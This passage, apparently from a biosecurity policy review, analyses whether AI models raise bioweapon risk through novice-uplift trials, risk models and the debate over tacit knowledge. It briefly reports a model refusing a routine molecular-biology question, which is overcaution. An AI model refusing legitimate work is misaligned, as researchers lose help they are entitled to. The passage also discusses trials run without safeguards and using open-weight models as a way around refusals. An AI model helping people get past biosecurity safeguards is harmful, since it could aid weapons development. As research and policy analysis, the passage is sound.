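| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
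| Operational success, given laboratory success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Share of expected attempts | 76% | 20% | 3% |

Multiplying the central estimates in the other rows gives the numbers of capable people and the shares of attempts. The total is 97,500 capable people, and the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15%. Righetti reports the same chance but 89,000 people. The counts differ slightly because Righetti's is the median of many simulations, which need not equal the product of central estimates.

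These inputs come from Righetti's detailed tables, because those in the executive summary don't reproduce the results. The summary doubles laboratory success in the last group to 0.1% and gives somewhat different operational rates, which together imply about 152,000 capable people. It also labels the operational success rate as the share of people who would be "caught or stopped", which is the opposite of how the model uses it.

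People with biology doctorates make up a fifth of those capable but three-quarters of the expected attempts, because Righetti assumes they are ten times as likely to try as science and engineering graduates. In the AI scenario, laboratory success rises to 40%, 11% and 1% in the three groups, and willingness to try doubles outside the doctoral group. The doctoral group's share of attempts then drops to about 21%. As in Sandberg and Nelson's model, making the steps easier shifts the likely source of an attack from a few experts to a much larger number of less skilled people.

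A moderate fall in the barrier, the same for everyone, could produce the whole elevenfold rise, which makes the scenario look less extreme. If skill is normally distributed within each group, lowering the barrier by one standard deviation would raise laboratory success from 20% to 56% among the doctorates, from 1% to 9% among the graduates and from 0.05% to 1.1% among the others. If operational success stayed the same, about 1.1 million people would be capable, close to Righetti's median of 981,000. The number of capable people with doctorates would nearly triple, while the number without a science degree would rise more than twentyfold.

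The model compares two situations but doesn't estimate how long the change between them would take. Many actors could cross the threshold within the months they needed to practise if a widely available AI model supplied the coaching, but the crossings could be spread over years if the improvement came through a long series of slightly better models.

### How uncertain are these numbers?

The 90% range for the number of capable people runs from 23,000 to 405,000 in the baseline and from 206,000 to 4.87 million in the AI scenario. The yearly chance of an epidemic runs from 0.02% to 1.4% in the baseline and from 0.15% to about 13% with AI. Both scenarios depend on many of the same uncertain inputs, such as how many people would try, so if the true baseline is near the top of its range, the true AI figure is probably high too. The overlap between the ranges therefore doesn't mean that AI might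 make no difference. The increase is built into the AI scenario, which assumes that AI has already passed a demanding test of laboratory help.

Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed Righetti's estimates and supplied their own. The median expert thought AI would raise the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, a proportional increase less than half of Righetti's, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.2% to 0.6%. These estimates only partly confirm Righetti's, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's figures and reasoning, which may have anchored them.

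The reviewers were less certain about outcomes further removed from the laboratory. Their median range covered about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for expected deaths. The number of people who could cross the threshold is therefore the best-supported of the three results, though estimates of laboratory success in the larger survey still differed by several orders of magnitude.

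### Planning help with and without laboratory help

Righetti's scenario combines laboratory and operational help, so it can't show what either would do alone. It also leaves the operational success rates unchanged, because Righetti reasons that AI's help with operations would roughly cancel out the lower ability of the newcomers, who would not have succeeded in the laboratory without AI.

Separating the two requires another assumption. The table below is this reference's own calculation, not Righetti's. It assumes that planning help prevents half of all operational failures, which raises operational success from 65% to 82.5% among people with biology doctorates and from 26% to 63% in the other groups. Laboratory help raises laboratory success as in Righetti's AI scenario. Willingness to try, the chance of escalation and newcomers' operational ability stay at their baseline values.

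| Help available | Capable people | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97,500 | 0.15% |
| Planning only | 214,000 | 0.24% |
| Laboratory only | 1,131,000 | 0.68% |
| Both | 2,696,000 | 1.38% |

Planning help adds about 116,000 capable people when laboratory work is still hard and about 1.56 million when it has become easier, more than thirteen times as many. Its effect on the chance of an epidemic grows only about eightfold, from 0.08 to 0.70 percentage points, because most of the newcomers are from groups less likely to try.

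The overhang also appears in Righetti's model, whose inputs were chosen for a different purpose, but it is weaker than in the two-stage example. The interaction between the two kinds of help accounts for about half of the increase in the chance of an epidemic, compared with 94% of the increase in success in the earlier example. Planning is less scarce in this model. Without laboratory help, AI that prevented every operational failure could raise the number of capable people only to 330,000, about 3.4 times the baseline, because many people who can do the laboratory work would already succeed at the rest.

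The laboratory-only figures are probably too high. If Righetti is right that newcomers would be less able than the people who can succeed today, fewer of them would manage the operation without planning help, so that help would matter more to them. Planning help might also lead people to choose a virus more likely to cause an epidemic. The table excludes this effect because the model counts the choice of virus under escalation. Including it would make planning help more valuable both before and after laboratory work became easier.

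## Has AI spread knowledge further than the ability to produce?

The calculation above assumed how much AI would help with planning and with laboratory work. Researchers have measured both in experiments with novices, using models from mid-2025. On computer-based biology questions, novices with AI did far better than novices who had only the internet. In a real laboratory, AI made little or no measurable difference to whether they finished. These results fit the first two premises of the overhang argument, that knowledge has spread and that production still holds most people back. But the fit is uncertain, because it is unclear how many novices can turn a model's answers into a workable plan, and bad advice from the models may have caused some of the laboratory failures.

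### What novices can answer with AI

The test of 322 practical laboratory questions mentioned earlier is the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Because experts wrote the questions, the score doesn't show what a novice could get out of the same model.

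*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task in one of these conditions. Those with AI could consult several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

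Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This appears to be an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in accuracy. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, it rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the 22.2% that experts scored without AI. Novices with AI also beat experts on a human pathogens test (41.3% to 31.0%) but lost to them on a general molecular biology test (25.3% to 32.5%). The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have done better with more time.

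The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, almost twice the average for novices who could consult it. About 83% of participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A novice can therefore get usable knowledge from a model without understanding it, but may also reject a correct answer because they can't tell that it's correct.

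AI didn't help with every task. On a long virology design exercise, novices with AI averaged 53.4% and novices without it 58.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to contribute. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. Although this is only one of eight results, it deserves extra attention because the exercise is closer to designing something than a multiple-choice question is. If giving participants the paper does explain the result, AI helps most with finding and selecting knowledge, and adds less for someone who already has a good source.

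### Can novices write a workable plan?

In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, a US research institute, published an early trial of whole biological attack plans. They found no statistically significant difference between plans written with AI and plans written with the internet alone.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes similar trials with later models. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, which biodefence experts then graded. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Participants who used Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. Anthropic presents these trials as an update to the RAND result, since AI models had improved greatly after 2023.

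A plan with fewer critical errors may still fail, because a single error can ruin it. In the product model, uplift in planning depends on how many more people end up with a workable plan, which an average score doesn't measure.

More recent evidence is less alarming. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial the company ran before releasing Beam, its first open-weight model. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Seventeen scored zero. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

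Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but its trial can't establish this because it had no internet-only group. The trial does show that access to a strong model isn't enough for most untrained people to write a plan of any value in an afternoon. Participants in Anthropic's trials had more time and a model with no safeguards, which may explain some of the difference in results.

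The one high score matters more for an overhang than the zeros do, because even if only a small share of novices can get a good plan from a model, that could be many people in a population of millions. But one high score in twenty is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 800 to one in four.

### What happened in the laboratory

The main evidence on production comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the trial whose participants preferred YouTube to any single AI model. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes it as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI and biology.

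The trial recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. All could use ordinary websites. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The organisers set goals but supplied no protocols, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

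The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks out of five, which involved growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

Both rates were far lower than the organisers had expected, as they had planned for 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The combined forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. METR reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

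AI looked more useful on individual tasks. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five, and the largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. This difference was significant, but it was one of several such comparisons and could have arisen by chance. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier.

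After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42 for a hypothetical typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 for the three core tasks together (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). AI may therefore have helped moderately or hindered slightly, but a very large effect is unlikely. The models of mid-2025 do not seem to have come close to producing the elevenfold rise in laboratory success among science and engineering graduates in Righetti's AI scenario.

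The trial tested only part of production access. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. A completion rate of 5% or 6% therefore overstates how many novices could do the equivalent work alone. But more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher. The researchers had expected this to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, so at least one part of the production barrier may be lower than many experts thought.

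### Smaller laboratory trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never done laboratory biology. Each participant attempted a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the completion rates hard to interpret.

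Their observations are more informative than the totals. An earlier version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but some users said its long answers slowed them down.

Anthropic had run an even smaller pilot in 2024, in which eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures. It showed no sign of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well.

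| Trial | Participants | AI models | Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Mid-2025 | Computer-based biology problems | About 17% correct | About 5% correct |
| Anthropic, planning | Not stated | Claude 4 and others | Written plan, two days | Much higher scores | Lower scores |
| Reflection AI | 20 | 2026, open-weight | Written plan, five hours | 17 of 20 scored zero | Not tested |
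| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | 153 | Mid-2025 | Three core laboratory tasks, eight weeks | 5.2% finished | 6.6% finished |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | o1 | One laboratory procedure, three days | 3 of 5 finished first time | 1 of 5 finished first time |
| Anthropic, laboratory | 8 | 2024 | Basic laboratory procedures | Did well | Did well |

The laboratory trials show that choosing a suitable task is hard. Almost everyone could complete the task in Anthropic's pilot, which left little room for AI to improve the result. The core tasks in the Active Site trial were so difficult that almost nobody could complete them, so even a substantial improvement would produce only a handful of extra successes. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that very few people should be able to complete a good task without AI, but a trial of such a task must be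 large or long enough for people with AI to complete it.

### How large is the gap?

The two largest trials are fairly natural to compare because they used models of the same generation and had similar success rates without AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, makes this comparison and infers that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

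The headline figures make the gap look wider than it is because 4.16, for computer-based tasks, is a ratio of odds, while 1.42, for laboratory tasks, is a ratio of success rates. Assuming a baseline success rate of 5%, the interval for computer-based tasks converts to a ratio of success rates between about 2.4 and 5.3. The interval for a typical laboratory task is 0.74 to 2.62, so the two barely overlap. The gap is probably real, but the intervals don't quite rule out that AI multiplies success rates by about two and a half in both settings.

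The trials also measured different things. On a multiple-choice test, the novice already knows what to ask the model, and a correct answer completes the task. In the laboratory, participants had to notice that something had gone wrong and describe it to the model, and they could still carry out good advice badly. Some of the gap therefore reflects the difficulty of using a model, as well as the physical skill the work requires.

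Professional scientists seem to experience something similar. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

### Is getting further without finishing latent uplift?

The AI group in the Active Site trial did not finish more often than the group without AI, but it got further. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

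This result suggests that AI helped. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps puts the probability that it did at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Treating the 22 steps as coin tosses makes the evidence look far stronger, because a result so favourable to AI would then happen about once in 180,000 tries. That calculation is misleading because the same people attempted all the steps, and nobody could complete a later step in a task without the earlier ones, so a small early lead would carry forward through the rest.

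If the lead was real, AI may have helped people through the early steps, after which they got stuck at a later one it couldn't help with. This would be latent uplift, since more of them would finish if the later step became easier. Many early steps were planning tasks, such as researching an approach and identifying materials, where a language model would be expected to help most. In the DNA task, the AI group led at every step except the last.

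Lack of time could also explain the pattern. Participants with AI may have worked faster and would have finished more often in a longer trial, even if AI had made no step easier. Their six-day lead in growing cells fits this explanation. Eight weeks is also short compared with the projects of six months or more that dominate Righetti's estimates, so the trial provides little evidence about the most persistent people.

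It is also possible that AI raised the completion rate and the trial was too small to show it. The researchers calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here means a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%.

The existing data can't separate these explanations, but a trial could if it gave some people in each group a technician to carry out the manual steps. If the technician helped AI users more than internet users, the AI users' lead had been latent uplift. This would be the four-way comparison needed in the two-stage example, with human help in place of a technology that doesn't yet exist. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a simpler change, splitting the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Everyone would then reach the later steps,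 and researchers could see where AI stopped helping.

Latent uplift is a reasonable interpretation of the results for now, but a modest, slow improvement in overall success would produce much the same results.

### Did bad advice cause some of the failures?

A later reanalysis casts doubt on the idea that physical skill was the main obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) compared the AI group's conversations with their laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis recorded that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials chose correctly. But many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a design and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

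Among people with a workable approach, 41% completed the physical work. If all 60 had started with one and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who found the right approach may also have been better in the laboratory. But choosing the approach was a purely computational problem, the kind AI should be good at, and the models often got it wrong.

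This weakens the trial as evidence for the second premise. Some participants failed because they had the wrong information, so their failures don't show that production was the limiting stage. Better models could therefore raise success in the laboratory without any new machine or service. Better knowledge would then remove part of what looks like a production barrier, and risk would rise earlier than the overhang argument predicts.

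Rodriguez and colleagues say models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could show more uplift. The models in the Active Site trial are now well over a year old, and METR notes that four new frontier models came out during it. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

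METR also warns that a trial may underestimate what people could eventually do with the same model. Many users are slow to learn to use AI well, and other companies may take months to build useful tools around it. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, though some models could have examined pictures of a failed experiment. But people who uploaded more images or used AI more heavily were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped.

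Current models still have trouble with some laboratory decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects in drug discovery and genomics, each ending where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. They interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next step. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a novice wouldn't know which hint to give.

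Older benchmarks may have missed weaknesses like this because their questions are too tidy. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI is concerned that charts and images selected for scientific papers lack the ambiguity and failures of ordinary laboratory work.

### Does anyone need to learn the knowledge in advance?

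The trials provide little evidence that knowledge has "spread" in the sense that people are learning how to plan a weapon and will remember it when production becomes easier. Zhang and colleagues measured how well people answered while they could use a model, but didn't test what they could answer afterwards. A participant who copied a correct answer may have learned almost nothing.

That may not matter for an overhang, because a person who had never thought about biology could start asking a model questions on the day a new laboratory service opened. The overhang depends on how many people can use a capable model at that time and how good the model is.

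Latent uplift doesn't have to build up person by person, because one new model can add to it for every user at once. Years of earlier use add little if people haven't retained what they read. Today's trials therefore measure only the current overhang. If production became easier in 2030, the size of the overhang would depend on the models available then.

Answers on demand are still an imperfect substitute for learning. Someone with no background may ask the wrong question or fail to notice a bad answer, as many participants did in the DNA task. This difference should shrink if models keep getting better at handling vague questions and correcting their users. Learning also has the advantage that no company can withdraw what a person knows.

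### Where the knowledge is stored

Most people who can get expert-level answers get them from closed models, which run on the developer's computers. METR suggests tightening these models' safeguards after a worrying trial result, but this would shrink the overhang only if the safeguards worked and users had no good alternative.

Zhang and colleagues are pessimistic about the safeguards of 2025. In their trial, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. But many of the questions gave a model little reason to refuse, which weakens this evidence. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Developers have also added stronger protections. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers that monitor questions and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous biological information.

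Stricter safeguards can also turn away legitimate users, who may then go elsewhere. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes an informal test in which a researcher and a colleague, an expert molecular biologist, asked several models a routine question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but all four open-weight models answered. The expert scored the best open-weight answers at 85%, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 5, a closed model. One of the 85% answers cost five cents. The test used one question and one judge, but it illustrates how people refused by one model may still get an answer from another.

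Reflection AI compared 13 open-weight models on several biology tests. On the text-only questions from a 2026 version of the Virology Capabilities Test, the best model scored 56.4%, while experts scored 21.1%. On the human pathogens test, all 13 scored between 48.3% and 61%, compared with a reference score of 31% for experts. The 2025 models in the trial by Zhang and colleagues averaged 41.1% on an earlier version of the pathogens test without human help. The versions may differ in difficulty, but people can probably now download models at least as knowledgeable as those that produced the uplift in that trial, so tightening safeguards on the original models would no longer remove it.

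Safeguards on open-weight models vary widely. In a test of 13 models with 398 high-risk biological requests, the most cautious model refused 77.1%, Beam refused 64.6%, and ten models refused fewer than 36%. These figures are for the models as released, before anyone had tried to remove the safeguards.

Not everyone who has a permanent copy of a model can run it. Beam has 501 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer. The researcher in the informal test used the open-weight models through a commercial service, which can block questions or close accounts. Such controls would stop some casual users, but not a person or group who can rent or buy enough hardware to run a copy privately.

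How long a restriction on a closed model stays useful depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Scores on the pathogens test suggest open-weight models matched the models of mid-2025 within about a year and a half. Reflection AI's comparison included only open-weight models, so it doesn't show how far they trail the newest closed ones. The lag in biology could grow if developers removed dangerous material from the training data of open-weight models.

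If open-weight models lagged closed ones by six months, a company that restricted a newly discovered biological capability in its own model would have that long before people could download a model with a similar capability. That might be enough time to warn governments or DNA suppliers, but it would be short compared with the years the production barrier might take to fall. The persistence premise looks strong for knowledge that open-weight models already contain. For abilities that only the newest closed models have, it depends on how soon developers release open-weight models that match them.

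## Could the production barrier fall, and would it fall for everyone together?

How fast the production barrier could fall depends partly on why production is hard. If the necessary skill takes years of working together to build, a new machine or a better AI model will lower the barrier slowly. If most of the skill takes weeks to learn, or a machine can replace it, the barrier could fall much faster. Specialists disagree about which is closer to the truth.

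### Five years at Stepnogorsk

The best-known evidence that instructions aren't enough comes from Stepnogorsk, a Soviet weapons plant in Kazakhstan. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar who interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, describes the case in *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. Scientists at a Russian institute who had designed an anthrax weapon sent samples of the agent and 400 pages of documentation to the plant. The plant's staff tried for two years to make the weapon and failed. They succeeded only after the designers came to work beside them, and then needed three more years of experiments to fit the process to the plant's equipment, its surroundings and their own expertise. The weapon they finally made differed from the original.

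Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026), in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, uses the case to dispute the claim that each new technology lets less skilled people make biological weapons. People have made this claim since the 1980s about synthetic biology, DNA synthesis, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI. She argues that a protocol contains only what its authors could put into words, and that the rest of the knowledge is spread between individuals, teams and organisations, where nobody can download it.

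Individuals build skill through years of practice and may not know which of their habits matter. In the interview, she describes a Belgian researcher who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning one manual technique. The researcher mastered it there but could not repeat it after returning to Belgium, perhaps because the water was different. Teams also develop knowledge that no single member has, and they tend to lose it when they break up. An organisation's routines and ways of sharing problems help or hinder everyone's learning.

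Secrecy makes all of this harder. A covert programme has to keep its members from talking freely, so someone with a problem may never meet the colleague who could solve it. Leaders also tend to appoint people they trust over people who know the subject, as when South Africa's programme put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities.

Past programmes fit her argument. According to *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a set of extracts from her 2014 book, the United States spent about $700 million over 27 years and ended up with a small arsenal based on half a dozen agents. Iraq worked for twenty years and produced bombs that would have destroyed most of their own contents. Aum Shinrikyo spent six years and about $10 million and failed at every stage.

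### Weeks or years?

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 RAND paper by Brent and McKelvey, rejects tacit knowledge as a reliable barrier. Its main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who built a bomb despite having no real scientific training. He learned to carry out difficult chemical syntheses, mostly from online sources, and repeatedly solved problems that the instructions did not cover. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that Brent and McKelvey divide tacit knowledge into separate abilities, such as choosing between alternatives or diagnosing a failure, and argue that an AI model can put guidance on each into words.

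Brent and McKelvey then questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because Brent and McKelvey held the conversations themselves and could ask the right questions and recognise good answers. The novices in the Active Site trial used newer models but often could do neither.

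*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, makes a more careful case. They say that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling a pipette to a senior scientist's judgement, which makes these different skills look like one very high barrier. They separate the skills by how long they take to learn.

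| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, and that many people have them. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. Teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

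These numbers support their argument less than they appear to, because most of those students had teachers and a working laboratory. The Active Site trial is a better test of learning alone, and its results partly support both sides. Many novices learned to grow cells without a teacher, as Jia and colleagues would expect, but very few completed all three core tasks, so learning one skill in weeks doesn't mean someone can learn all the necessary ones that quickly.

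### What the two sides disagree about

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees with Jia and colleagues about the timescales more than their papers' titles suggest. Adapting a process to local conditions took three years at Stepnogorsk, and Jia and colleagues also estimate that this skill takes months to years to acquire. The two papers differ over whether an attacker would need it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks everyone does, because water, materials, equipment and expertise vary from place to place. Jia and colleagues reply that some expert judgement is hard to acquire but unnecessary for a dangerous outcome.

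Neither answer can be right for every procedure. Students in many countries carry out standard laboratory exercises without years of local adjustment, while the Belgian researcher could not move a single technique between two good laboratories. To assess a particular project, someone would have to work out which steps resemble the student exercises and which resemble the Belgian case. The Active Site trial can't settle this, because the organisers supplied a laboratory already set up for the work.

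Brent and McKelvey also define tacit knowledge differently from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. They treat it as a set of abilities that an AI model can describe. She objects to reducing it to techniques and tips that people could put into words, because she thinks much of it can't be. One of her examples includes both knowledge that can be put into words and knowledge that can't. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported measurements of sapphire quality that Western scientists thought were made up. After the Soviet Union collapsed, one of the physicists showed a British laboratory the trick, which was to grease a thread with human skin oil instead of animal grease. That takes one sentence to explain, so an AI model with that information could have passed it on. But the British team still needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet results.

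The term "communal" tacit knowledge causes similar confusion. When Sandbrink suggests that AI could replace it, he means knowledge from several specialisms, which a model trained on all of them might well combine. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses the term for what a particular team learns by working together, which a model can't have been trained on if the team never wrote it down.

### Is a state programme the right comparison?

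Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's most detailed evidence comes from states, which set themselves a harder task than a small group might. Stepnogorsk had to produce a weapon in quantity, and military programmes needed agents that would survive storage and release from a munition. Much of the difficulty she describes comes from scaling up, stabilising and delivering an agent. A group that wanted one small batch could skip some of that work, but it would still need a way to release the agent.

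On the other hand, states had far more help than a small group would. Vector, another Soviet facility, started with leading virologists and had experienced weapons scientists to train them, and it still needed about five years to learn the work. A small group would have fewer specialists, less money and no one to ask. Comparing such a group to a state therefore exaggerates both the task and the resources available for it, and there is no obvious way to tell which error is larger.

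Aum Shinrikyo is a closer match, but it is one group that worked before today's AI models and had poorly qualified scientists. Even if such a group had a one-in-five chance of success, it would probably fail.

Breivik is closer still to the lone attacker in Righetti's model, but he worked with chemicals. Brent and McKelvey assert that his syntheses were more complex than the laboratory work needed for animal viruses. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would answer that complexity isn't the main problem, because chemicals are fairly stable while living organisms change and react to how people handle them. Breivik is also well known because his bomb worked, and nobody has counted the people who tried something similar and gave up. His case shows that an untrained person can acquire difficult technical skills alone, but not how often that happens.

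This dispute matters to the overhang argument mainly because it affects how quickly the ability to produce weapons could spread. In the interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not rule out that AI could one day help someone make a biological weapon. Her argument implies that even if a new tool reached everyone on the same day, each group would have to make it work in its own laboratory, and some would take years longer than others. If Jia and colleagues are right that people can learn the necessary skills in weeks or months, many more people could become able to make a weapon soon after the tool appeared.

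### AI coaching at the bench

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models, anticipated the overhang problem. It defended testing for knowledge partly because bottlenecks in equipment and materials might not last as laboratory automation, outsourcing and community laboratories advanced. AI coaching needs the least new equipment of the changes that could lower the production barrier.

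The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI systems can now give tailored advice in real time by video and audio, and can supply some kinds of practical knowledge that people usually gain in a laboratory. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told an interviewer she doubted that a machine could look at a dish and judge whether the cells were healthy. She also argues that people without training can't tell good advice from bad. This fits what happened in the Active Site trial, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the objection may weaken as models improve. Users would still need manual skill, and Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* attributes laboratory skill to hands-on mentorship.

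AI may be better at the fourth skill in SecureBio's table, adapting a protocol. For *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio asked GPT-5 to improve a routine method for joining pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria. The model proposed 44 versions of the first step over five rounds, seeing the results of each round before suggesting the next, and 13 versions of the second step in a single batch. The best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA, and repeated experiments confirmed the gain.

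Most of that came from the second step, where a simple change in handling raised the yield about 36-fold. Scientists usually avoid such handling because they consider the cells fragile, so the model did more than repeat what experts already do.

Still, the result is weak evidence about what novices could do. Professional scientists carried out every experiment, so the model received clean results. When the scientists retested the eight most promising versions of the first step, many of the gains shrank. OpenAI also describes the improvement as specific to its own set-up. A method with a higher yield might give clumsy users more room for error, but nobody tested that, and the original method already worked.

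A coaching model would reach all its users at once, though they would still need practice and a laboratory. If open-weight models became good coaches, this route would be the hardest to control, because nobody could deny coaching to a user with a private copy.

### Laboratories that run themselves

An automated laboratory could remove the need for hands-on laboratory skill. The most advanced published example in biology is AutoDNA, which scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. A user asks in ordinary language for an experiment. AI agents then search the literature, choose materials, write a plan, turn it into code, run the instruments and use the results to plan the next attempt.

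AutoDNA's design matters for the question of skill. According to the Chinese newspaper report *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), experts using earlier systems set up the instruments and fixed the procedure in advance, and AI helped only with separate parts such as searching papers or analysing data. AutoDNA's builders instead gave the AI a description of what each instrument can do and a standard way to use it, so the AI could put together procedures itself. In the longest demonstration, the system stored digital information in DNA and read it back correctly, using 11,382 hardware operations.

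Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies, fixed a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals. The researchers did not test whether novices could do dangerous work with the system or measure how much it would help them.

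AutoDNA therefore mostly shifts the need for skill from the person requesting an experiment to the people who build and maintain the laboratory. The requester may need very little skill, but AutoDNA doesn't help someone who has no such laboratory and no staff to run one.

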